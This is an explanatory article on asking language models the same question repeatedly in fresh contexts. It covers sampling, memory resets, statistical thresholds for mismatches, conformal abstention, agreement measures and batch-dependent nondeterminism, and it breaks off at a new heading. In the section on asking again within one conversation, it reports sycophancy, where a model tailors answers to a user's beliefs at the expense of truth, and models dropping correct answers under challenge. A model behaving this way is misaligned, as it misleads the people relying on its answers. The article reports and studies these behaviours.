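# Asking a language model the same question again in a fresh context: what changed answers reveal

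## What a repeat test is and why the context is reset

A repeat test asks a language model the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and compares the answers. It is easy to run because it needs neither an answer key nor access to the model's internals. Suppose someone asks a chatbot in five new conversations who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. Four replies name Michio Sugeno and one names Toshiyuki Yamasaki.

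One reader might conclude that the model knows the answer and slipped once, another that it is 80% sure, and a third that it has no view, because it named two different people for the same prize. The right answer is Sugeno, but the five replies don't show that, and a four-to-one split in favour of Yamasaki would look just as convincing. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes repeated asking as a measure of a model's self-confidence, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

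### Where the five answers come from

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The context window is the limited span of tokens available to the model at any step, including both the input and what the model has already written.

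Temperature controls how much chance enters the sampling. If token *i* has score *x*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of picking it is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/T)}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the software picks the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 98% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the token with the highest score. Identical input should then give identical output, but in practice it sometimes doesn't because of how computers do arithmetic, which a later section explains.

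Many strings of tokens can express the same answer ("Sugeno", "It was Michio Sugeno"). Adding up the probabilities of the strings for each answer gives the answer distribution, which is the probability that a model gives each possible answer to one question under fixed settings. The answers in the five conversations are five draws from this distribution. One unchanging distribution can produce all five, so the odd reply doesn't necessarily mean that anything in the model changed.

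### What a new conversation removes

The model itself keeps nothing between conversations. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers normally send the full history of a conversation with every new message. A chat seems continuous because the whole transcript serves as input at every turn. Both companies also offer to store the transcript, but the model still receives it as input. Anthropic lets developers write the model's earlier turns themselves, which gives experimenters an easy way to plant an answer.

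A context reset means starting again without that transcript, so the model can't see its earlier answer. In consumer apps, clicking "new chat" may not achieve this. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory is on by default for individual plans and carries details from one chat into the next. A user can switch it off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes two versions of temporary chat, and only the "Unpersonalized" version leaves out memories, custom instructions and plugins. Even then, OpenAI may use some information from earlier conversations for safety purposes. Sending only the question through the developer interface gives a cleaner reset.

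### Asking again in the same conversation

If the five questions had come in a single conversation, the input would have included the first answer from the second question onwards. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much an earlier answer in the input affects a later one. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, and then a second prompt asking for a final answer. In half of the conditions the transcript showed the model's first answer, and in the other half the letters "xx" replaced it. The second prompt also included advice attributed to a fictitious second model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out.

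Across all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised its confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities of the answer tokens, rescaled to fit the model's actual accuracy. With blank advice, Gemma's confidence exceeded that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner by an average of 0.001 when the first answer was hidden and 0.21 when it was visible. Much of the apparent conviction in a repeated answer comes from having the first answer in the transcript.

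Copying only partly explains why a model repeats an earlier answer it can see. In a side experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, against 8.8% for its own answers, so it was still processing the question. But models do sometimes copy literally. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, replaced earlier replies with the single word "Noted." One model, Kimi-VL-A3B, then copied "Noted." into its final turn on 2,126 of 3,218 questions. In a separate test on six models, planting a consistent wrong answer lowered every model's accuracy, by amounts ranging from 2.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

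A model is more likely to repeat its earlier answer when it can see it, but a challenge such as "Are you sure?" makes it more likely to change that answer. The challenge contains no evidence about the question, but people seldom ask it when they are happy with an answer, so it hints that something was wrong. Training can strengthen this effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes how rewarding the replies that human raters prefer can produce sycophancy, in which a model tailors its answers to a user's beliefs at the expense of truth.

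*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions at a temperature of zero, following each question with the same short challenge nine times in a row. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, "Think again" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. "You are wrong" lowered it slightly more (41.0% to 29.1%), and "Are you sure?" lowered it less (41.4% to 36.4%). As a control, the researchers repeated 500 questions nine times with no challenge, and accuracy moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%. They do not specify whether those repetitions shared a conversation, and they give no error bars. The models are also old and mostly small.

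The drop is easy to over-read as the model losing its grip on the mathematics. He and colleagues describe the process with two rates: the chance that a right answer turns wrong at the next turn, *p*(TF), and the chance that a wrong answer turns right, *p*(FT). If the rates stay constant, accuracy drifts towards

$$\frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF}+p_{FT}}$$

wherever it began. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, for instance, it ends at one third. A model that starts above its long-run value will lose accuracy by switching, and one that starts below will gain. This is roughly what happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, where GPT-4.1-nano began near 10% and rose by about two points under the same prompts. He and colleagues suggest random switching away from wrong answers as the likely cause.

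Challenging an answer within one conversation measures how well it holds up under social pressure, which is useful to know but differs from the answer distribution. Steady agreement within one conversation is no better as evidence of that distribution, because the model may simply be continuing a text that already contains its answer. Lin calls this agreement "a discourse property of autoregressive generation".

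### Exact repeats, reworded repeats and added context

In an exact repeat, the researcher resets the context and asks the question again in the same words and with the same settings. Those settings include the provider, the model and its version, as well as sampling parameters such as temperature. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to record all of these, along with the date of the query, the exact prompts and the raw outputs. A provider can update a model without announcing it, so the same question asked twice, a month apart, may go to two different systems.

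A reworded repeat changes the wording of a question but keeps its meaning and the settings fixed. Whether the meaning has stayed the same is a matter of judgement. One of He and colleagues' rewordings turns a problem about the price of six flower pots into one about six picture frames. This is fair enough for a test of mathematics, because the arithmetic and the answer are unchanged, but it would not work for a question of fact, where changing the subject changes the question.

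The last kind keeps the question and adds context around it, such as an unrelated discussion, a user's opinion or another model's advice. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model and found that some got different answers in different conversations. This generally happened more often when the conversation had stayed on one topic. Telling a model to "Think again" is also a repeat of this kind, because the model receives every conversation as a transcript, which in this case adds its own answer and a challenge to it.

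Exact and reworded repeats have older counterparts in psychology. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same person takes the same test on separate occasions, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between equivalent versions of a test. Lin applies the first term to repeats of one prompt and the second to prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. People remember their earlier answers, so psychologists leave a gap between sessions (eight weeks, in one study of a standard personality inventory that Lin's review cites), and even then some memory may survive. With a model, the experimenter can remove that memory completely by resetting the context.

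The comparison also shows that a test must be reliable to be very informative, but that reliability is not enough. A test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can reach a correlation of about 0.63 at most. Lin's example of a reliable but uninformative test is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time and indicates little about the water's temperature.

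Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A later section discusses the empirical question of whether the four-out-of-five share in the Rosenblatt example counts as 80% confidence in this sense. The literature uses "self-consistency" in two ways. One is as the name of a method for improving answers, in which a program samples several solutions to one problem and keeps the most common answer. The other, which is used here, means only that a model's repeated answers agree.

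### What a changed answer could mean

The one reply that named Yamasaki has at least five possible explanations, and they call for different tests.

The least interesting reason an answer can change is computing noise. Small rounding differences between runs can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores, and everything after that token may then differ. Such a change results from how the computation ran and is very little evidence about the prize, except that the scores must have been close.

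Answers may also differ because the question is ambiguous. A model asked for the population of Cambridge could give the English city's figure in one conversation and the Massachusetts city's in the next, and both would be correct. If the answers agree once the question names the country, the ambiguity caused the difference.

Most people interpret a changed answer as a sign that the model was uncertain, and some direct evidence supports this. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, when the first answer was removed and the advice was blank, the rate of changed answers fell linearly as the model's initial confidence rose. That condition is close to a repeat test, but not identical, because the second prompt contained extra text.

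A more radical possibility is that the model has no belief about the matter and produces whatever name fits the sentence. Lin cites work in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts, which is hard to describe as being unsure between the two. For the Rosenblatt question, though, uncertainty and the absence of a belief could produce the same four-to-one split, so counting answers can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a view of what a belief is, and tests beyond repeating the question.

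Finally, the model may have adapted its answer to its audience. Exact repeats after a reset keep the audience constant, so this explanation mostly applies to repeats with added context. Advice from someone who is right 70% of the time is evidence, so a small shift in response is reasonable. But when Gemma was not shown its first answer, it changed its answer in 85.0% of the cases where the advice opposed it, and its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would warrant.

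A changed answer of this kind may also leave the model's internal state partly as it was. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied AI agents that gave in to a majority on questions with an intermediate step. In all four models, the researchers could still read the original intermediate fact from the agents' internal activity, even after removing the agent's earlier answer from the transcript. The same fact was also readable in agents that had never answered, so the result may show only that the model works the fact out afresh from the question, not that it privately disagrees with the majority.

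## What a mismatch threshold means statistically

Repeated answers will sometimes disagree even when the model hasn't changed, so anyone running a repeat test has to set a mismatch threshold, the point at which there is too much disagreement. Setting it mostly takes elementary probability, and small tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to.

### How often two repeats disagree

Suppose a model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and repeats are independent of one another. The chance that two repeats both give answer *i* is *p*ᵢ². Adding these up over all the answers gives the chance of a match, and what remains is the chance of a mismatch:

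$$P(\text{mismatch}) = 1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model names Sugeno 80% of the time and Yamasaki 20% of the time, two repeats match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and disagree with probability 0.32. The disagreement rate is higher than Yamasaki's 20% share because the Yamasaki answer can come first or second in a mismatched pair.

A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of serious instability. Suppose the model splits its answers either 50/50 or 80/20, and both seem equally likely beforehand. The even split produces a mismatch 50% of the time and the 80/20 split 32% of the time, so one mismatch raises the probability of the even split from 50% to only 61%. A match is weaker evidence, raising the probability of the 80/20 split from 50% to 58%. If the alternative to an even split is a very stable 95/5 split, both results are more informative, especially a mismatch. A mismatch then raises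 the probability of the even split to 84%, while a match raises the probability of the 95/5 split to only 64%.

A match is stronger evidence against random guessing when a question has many possible wrong answers. A model that picked evenly among ten names would agree with itself only 10% of the time, so a match is decent evidence that the model isn't guessing that way. A match is not evidence against the model always guessing the same wrong name, because those answers would match too.

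With more than two repeats, the natural estimate of the mismatch rate is the share of pairs that disagree. Five answers form ten pairs. If the answers split four to one, four pairs disagree, so the estimate is 0.4. Putting the observed shares (0.8 and 0.2) into the formula gives 0.32. This method underestimates the rate on average because it also compares each answer with itself.

All of this assumes that the repeats are independent. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, lists ways this assumption can fail, such as a change of model version partway through or effects of how servers batch requests. If the repeats have correlation ρ, then *K* of them carry about as much information as *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, ten repeats are equivalent to about five independent ones.

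### Two ways for a threshold to fail

A threshold turns a count of answers into a decision to pass a question or flag it as unstable. To judge how well it works, the experimenter must define "stable", for instance as the most probable answer having a probability of at least 0.9. The threshold can then go wrong by flagging a stable question or passing an unstable one.

The simplest rule requires all the repeats to agree. If a model gives its main answer to a question with probability 0.9, three repeats all give that answer 0.9³ = 73% of the time, and five repeats do so 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The rule therefore flags 27% of such questions with three repeats and 41% with five. MASK, an honesty test described in a later section, uses a consistency rule to decide whether a model has a belief.

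Other rules allow some dissent. If an answer has probability *p*, the chance that at least *m* of *n* repeats give it is

$$\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

The table below uses this formula to work out how often a question with two possible answers passes each rule.

| Probability of the main answer | 3 of 3 agree | 5 of 5 agree | At least 9 of 10 agree | 10 of 10 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
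| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 91% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 74% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 33% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 17% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.2% |

Adding repeats to an "all must agree" rule catches more unstable questions but also flags more stable ones. Going from three repeats to five cuts the share of evenly split questions that pass from 25% to 6%, while flagging many more questions at 0.9 and 0.95. Reducing both errors requires more repeats and a rule that tolerates some disagreement. Compared with five out of five, the nine-in-ten rule passes more of the questions at 0.9 and fewer of the evenly split ones, but it takes twice as many queries.

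The mix of questions also matters. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions have a main answer with probability 0.95, and the other 100 are evenly split between two answers. A rule that requires all three answers to match flags about 128 of the stable questions and 75 of the unstable ones. Most of the flagged questions are stable because the set contains many more stable questions.

### The nine-in-ten rule in practice

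In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM Research Brazil applied a rule of this kind to open models. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and labelled the model SURE if at least nine answers were identical, and UNSURE otherwise. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge and has four options per question, and MedQA, which has 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. They ran all the tests at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and prompted the models to give the letter of their choice first so that the answers were easy to compare.

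Pinhanez and colleagues justify the threshold of nine by comparing the model to an oracle, an idealised machine that guesses correctly at a fixed rate *r*. The binomial sum above, with *r* in place of *p*, gives the oracle's chance of getting at least *m* answers right out of ten. A machine guessing at random among five options would get all ten right about once in ten million attempts. They then calculate how high *r* must be for the oracle "to always get" at least *m* right. They report 0.93 for six out of ten, which they consider too lax, and above 0.9999 for ten out of ten, which they consider excessive. Nine out of ten corresponds to 0.99 in their calculation, so they call a model that passes "0.99-consistent".

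One problem is that the oracle calculation is about right answers, while the SURE rule is about identical ones, so a model that picks the same wrong option every time counts as SURE. Pinhanez and colleagues do point out that being SURE is not the same as being correct. Another problem is that they don't say how close to certainty "always" has to be. An oracle with a rate of 0.93 gets at least six of ten right 99.97% of the time, and meeting the nine-in-ten rule that often would require a rate of about 0.997.

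The bigger problem is that passing doesn't show that a model has *p* = 0.99. A model with *p* = 0.99 passes 99.6% of the time, but one with *p* = 0.9 passes 74% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.8 passes 38% of the time. Nine agreements in ten give a one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* of only about 0.61, meaning that if *p* were any lower, nine or more agreements would occur less than 5% of the time. Ten in ten raises the bound to about 0.74. Reaching a bound of 0.9 takes 29 unanimous repeats, and reaching 0.99 takes 299. The rule is still a usable threshold, but the 0.99 in its name only means that a model with that *p* will almost always pass.

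Mouzouni derived a rule for certifying a model's most likely answer that is valid whenever the experimenter stops sampling and however many answers are possible. At a 5% error rate, the rule can't certify an answer before the 53rd sample, even if every answer so far has been identical.

The next table gives the MMLU-Redux results for the six models outside IBM's Granite family. The first number in each cell is the share of questions on which the model was SURE, and the second is its accuracy on those questions.

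| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53%, 0.81 | 25%, 0.93 | 11%, 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79%, 0.73 | 62%, 0.80 | 50%, 0.86 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74%, 0.55 | 49%, 0.65 | 34%, 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98%, 0.81 | 96%, 0.82 | 94%, 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99%, 0.71 | 98%, 0.71 | 98%, 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96%, 0.84 | 91%, 0.87 | 87%, 0.88 |

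The larger models were SURE on nearly every question, including many they got wrong. At the lowest temperature, Mixtral was SURE on 99% of the questions and right on 71% of those, so it gave a consistent wrong answer to 29% of the whole benchmark. Because almost every question was labelled SURE, the label was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. For the small models, the label did separate better answers from worse ones. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B was right on 59% of all questions and 81% of its SURE questions.

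The paper contains a few slips, none of which changes the figures above. The original table lists the share of questions on which Llama-3-8B was SURE and wrong as "104%", which must be 10% for the row to add up. The rows for two Granite models, an 8B and a 2B, are identical in every cell, although their results differ on MedQA, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The paper's total of 26 models counts eight twice because they appear on both benchmarks, so there are 18 distinct models.

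Raising the temperature made Llama-3-8B SURE less often (from 53% to 11%) and right more often when it was SURE (from 81% to 94%). The temperature formula explains a good part of this. With two options, the leading option's score must be ahead by about 0.66 to give it a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 0.3, and by about 2.2 at a temperature of 1. So an answer the model gives 66% of the time at a temperature of 1 comes up 90% of the time at 0.3. The same 90% threshold is therefore much stricter at a high temperature, and it means very little if the temperature isn't reported with it.

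On MedQA, a stricter test for SURE did not make the SURE answers more accurate. As the temperature rose, Llama-3-8B's share of SURE questions fell from 72% to 25%, and its accuracy on them fell from 0.53 to 0.41. One possible reason is that the model strongly favored wrong options on material it didn't know. Another possible reason is formatting. Llama 1 7B, the oldest model in the set, was SURE on 16% to 20% of the MedQA questions and got none of those right, which is far worse than guessing. Some unreadable replies may have been counted as consistent wrong answers.

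Pinhanez and colleagues also conclude that, at low temperatures, a model's accuracy on its SURE questions correlates with its overall accuracy. On MMLU-Redux the correlation was 0.70 at a temperature of 0.3, but only 0.08 at 0.7 and 0.18 at 1.0. On MedQA it was at least 0.76 at every temperature.

### Setting the threshold from labelled questions

Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the binomial formula can't determine. Often people care about passing on wrong answers rather than unstable ones, and in that case they need a set of questions with known answers.

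Suppose releasing a wrong answer costs *c*ᵥ and withholding a right one costs *c*ᵣ. Releasing an answer is the cheaper option when its probability of being right exceeds

$$\frac{c_v}{c_v+c_r}$$

If giving a wrong answer is nine times as bad as withholding a right one, an answer should be given only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right. On MMLU-Redux, Llama-3-8B's SURE answers were right 81% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, which is below that standard. At 0.7 they were right 93% of the time, but the model was SURE on only a quarter of the questions. The tradeoff was less lopsided on MedQA for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medical model in the same study. At 0.7, it was SURE on 60% of the questions and got 79% of those right, compared with 70% of all questions.

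A threshold picked for its accuracy on labelled questions may have looked good enough partly by luck. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their program takes one answer at temperature zero and ten more at 0.9, then counts how many of the ten match the first. If the count is below a threshold λ, the program abstains, for example by saying "I don't know".

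To set λ, they run the program on *n* labelled questions and count the wrong answers, *k*, that each possible threshold would let through. They then choose the lowest λ for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where α is the error rate they are willing to accept. With 99 labelled questions and a target of 10%, the rule may let through at most nine wrong answers. The added 1 allows for the chance that the next question will be an error as well. On average, the error rate on a new question then stays at or below α, whatever the model's faults, provided that the new question and the labelled ones are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information.

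They tested this with Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere. With 3,200 labelled questions and a 10% target, the program abstained on about 11% of questions when it counted matches and about 22% when it used the probability of the answer's tokens as the score. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well. With only 15 labelled questions and a 10% target, the formula permits no errors, and the match-counting program abstained on 58% of questions on average.

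The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the program abstains. If the program abstains on half of them, a 10% error rate overall could mean that 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over possible labelled sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter versions that hold with high probability. A program that always abstains satisfies the guarantee trivially, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out about its own use of the method on step-by-step reasoning.

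*From Debate to Decision* (2026), a study of models that debate a question and pool their probabilities, compares conformal calibration with simpler rules, such as a fixed cut-off that allows action only when the top answer has a pooled probability of at least 0.95. The simpler rules aren't guaranteed to work equally well on new data, and when one of them withholds an answer, it doesn't identify which alternatives remain plausible.

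Mouzouni's version keeps the alternative answers. Mouzouni asks the model each question ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by frequency. The labelled questions then determine how many of the top groups to keep so that they include an acceptable answer with the desired probability. Mouzouni also reports a "reliability level", roughly the share of questions on which the most frequent answer is acceptable. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4.1 itself judged which answers were acceptable, without reference answers.

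Mouzouni's method is weaker on harder questions. If a model never produces the right answer in ten attempts, no threshold on those attempts can recover it. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU with a 90% target, the procedure had to warn on 89% of the questions that the right answer might not be among the samples. Those warnings count towards the guarantee. Without them, the sets contained an acceptable answer 84% of the time.

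### When two answers count as the same

So far, mismatches have been easy to recognise, like a different letter or name. With numbers and free text, someone has to decide which differences matter, and this decision can change the mismatch rate as much as the threshold does.

Numerical answers are usually compared within a tolerance. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, sets one for each numerical question. It requires exact answers for counts up to 50 and for inherently exact quantities, and allows an error of about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. For example, the correct number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and the benchmark accepts any answer from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5% to 58.4%.

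Sometimes an absolute threshold is more suitable than a percentage. *SpatialBench* (2025), a set of biology data-analysis tasks, allows an error of 50 cells in a count of 1,374,915, because reasonable differences in the order of filtering steps can shift the count by about that much. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) converts units, then allows a 5% error. At that level, the exact threshold no longer made much difference to the results.

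To set the tolerances for *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, researchers randomly changed the problems' decimal inputs by up to 0.05% and recorded how far the answers moved. They then chose the tightest standard tolerance that covered nearly all of the movement plus rounding. Some mistakes still fell within the tolerance. In one kind of calibration problem, checking the final answer never showed that either of two correction factors had been left out, because the omission changed the result too little.

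These tolerances compare an answer with a reference value, whereas a repeat test compares answers with each other. Two answers that are each within 5% of the truth can be about 10% apart. Two answers can also match a third without matching each other. With a 5% tolerance, 100 and 108 both match 104, but 100 doesn't match 108. These three answers could count as one group or two, depending on which comparison came first. One way to avoid this is to compare every answer with the median.

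Medical researchers have a standard way to describe the ordinary variation between repeated measurements. *Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography*, a study of eye scans, multiplies the standard deviation of repeated measurements on the same person by 2.77 to get a limit, and 95% of pairs should differ by less than that. The same calculation works for a model's numerical answers. But the limit reflects how much the model usually varies, so an erratic model gets a high limit, and people still have to judge how large a difference matters.

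Deciding whether two answers match is harder with free text. For each of their datasets, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked by hand whether 100 model answers matched their reference answers. On TriviaQA, counting two answers as the same if they shared enough words made no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences, where answers can run to a paragraph, this method made 45 mistakes when word overlap was measured by F1 and 13 when it was measured by recall. Asking the model to rate the similarity of the two texts, and counting ratings of 7 or more as matches, made only 4 mistakes. They chose the cut-off of 7 using those same 100 pairs, so the error on new pairs could be somewhat higher. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) shows how to set this matching threshold and the abstention threshold together from one labelled set.

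Small matching errors add up because repeated answers require many comparisons. Five answers form ten pairs. If all five mean the same thing, and a matcher wrongly separates 4% of such pairs with independent errors, it will find at least one false mismatch about a third of the time. The opposite error, merging answers that differ in meaning, makes the model look more stable than it is. Both errors also affect methods that measure how answers spread over meanings, such as semantic entropy, which a later section covers.

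Some cases need a rule for how to count them more than they need a better matcher. "Paris" and "London" are equally good replies to a request for a European capital, so a mismatch there reveals nothing about what the model knows. A reply of "I don't know" neither agrees with "Sugeno" nor contradicts it. Haas and colleagues put such replies in a separate category, along with those that list several candidates without choosing one. To find the cases that were hardest for their automatic grader, they had it score each response ten times at a temperature of 2, then read the responses with the most disagreement among the scores.

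### Correcting for agreement by chance

A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the question, will agree with itself on 82% of pairs of repeated answers (0.81 + 0.01). Its answers contain no information about the questions, even though that rate looks fairly stable. Chance-corrected measures account for this by comparing agreement between repeats of the same question with agreement between answers to different questions.

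Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that began as a way to check whether human coders agree, is

$$\alpha_K = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between answers to the same question and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled across questions. For answers in categories, *D*ₒ is the average mismatch rate and *D*ₑ is essentially the mismatch formula applied to the pooled answers. The yes-saying model has 0.18 for both, so its alpha is zero. A model with the same overall share of yeses and a mismatch rate of 0.09 would agree with itself 91% of the time and have an alpha of only 0.5. On open questions such as who won which prize, answers to different questions hardly ever coincide, so *D*ₑ is close to 1 and the correction makes little difference.

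By convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 counts as reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies these cut-offs to models. Models that grade other models' answers can score well below both. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three runs of the same grader on MTBench, a set of conversation tasks, gave an alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3.

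For numerical answers, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation is 1 when every repeat of a question gives the same number. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting it with accuracy and the within-question variance. It can be very close to alpha. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) computed both from ten runs per simulated respondent. For one survey item, the two values were 0.600 and 0.601 with GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.970 and 0.968 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

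*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models score the same responses 50 times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and across both models 45% of the variance in scores came from repeats of the same question. The standard deviation within a question was about 0.6 points, so by the 2.77 rule two scorings of one response could differ by about 1.7 points.

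The intraclass correlation also depends on how varied the questions are. If the variance between questions in that experiment had been ten times as large, the same amount of noise would have given a value of about 0.93, so Mustahsan and colleagues' advice to report the within-question variance too is sensible. Neither alpha nor the intraclass correlation shows whether a particular question is stable, since both describe a whole set of questions.

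Comparing different versions of the intraclass correlation can reveal a systematic shift between runs. An "absolute agreement" version falls when every answer in one run scores higher than in the others, while a "consistency" version is unaffected. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, along with the simple version above. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the scores shifted together between runs. An unannounced update to a language model between two sessions could cause this, whereas random sampling would scatter the answers in both directions.

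## Why identical questions get different answers

At any temperature above zero, identical questions usually get different answers because of random sampling. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number in that range and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If "Sugeno" covers the range up to 0.8 and "Yamasaki" the rest, a draw of 0.43 gives "Sugeno" and a draw of 0.91 gives "Yamasaki". Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so one unusual draw can change the rest of the answer.

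The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, points out that sampling is therefore repeatable in principle. If two copies of a model have the same input and seed, they compute the same probabilities, get the same draw and pick the same token, so their inputs still match at the next step. Chat services don't normally reuse a seed, so users get new draws each time.

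Sampling has a large effect on wording. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, gave GPT-4o-mini a set of everyday prompts 20 or 30 times each. The number of different texts was 24% of the number of runs at a temperature of zero and 99% at 0.7. But this measure counts every paraphrase as a different text, so 30 different responses to a prompt about starting a vegetable garden could all have given the same advice.

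### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

At a temperature of zero there is no random sampling, so the 24% needs another explanation. The most likely cause is rounding, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

Computers keep a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact sum of 1253.4 doesn't fit. The result of a longer sum can therefore depend on the order of addition:

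$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, so it is lost before the subtraction. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A model's token scores come from many long sums, so they also depend on the order of addition. A common explanation for the changed answers is that graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. The lab considers this incomplete. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. The routines that run language models also generally fix the order of their sums in advance.

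The software adds numbers in a fixed order, but that order depends on the size of the batch. Servers process requests from several users together, in a batch, because this is faster. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can complete a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and add the partial totals at the end. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the scores slightly.

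Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can't see or control. Most serving software lacks batch invariance, so the same request can get different results in batches of different sizes.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so at least 92% of pairs of responses differed somewhere. After the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 responses were identical.

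The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later implementation in SGLang, another program for serving models.

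### Different wording and different answers
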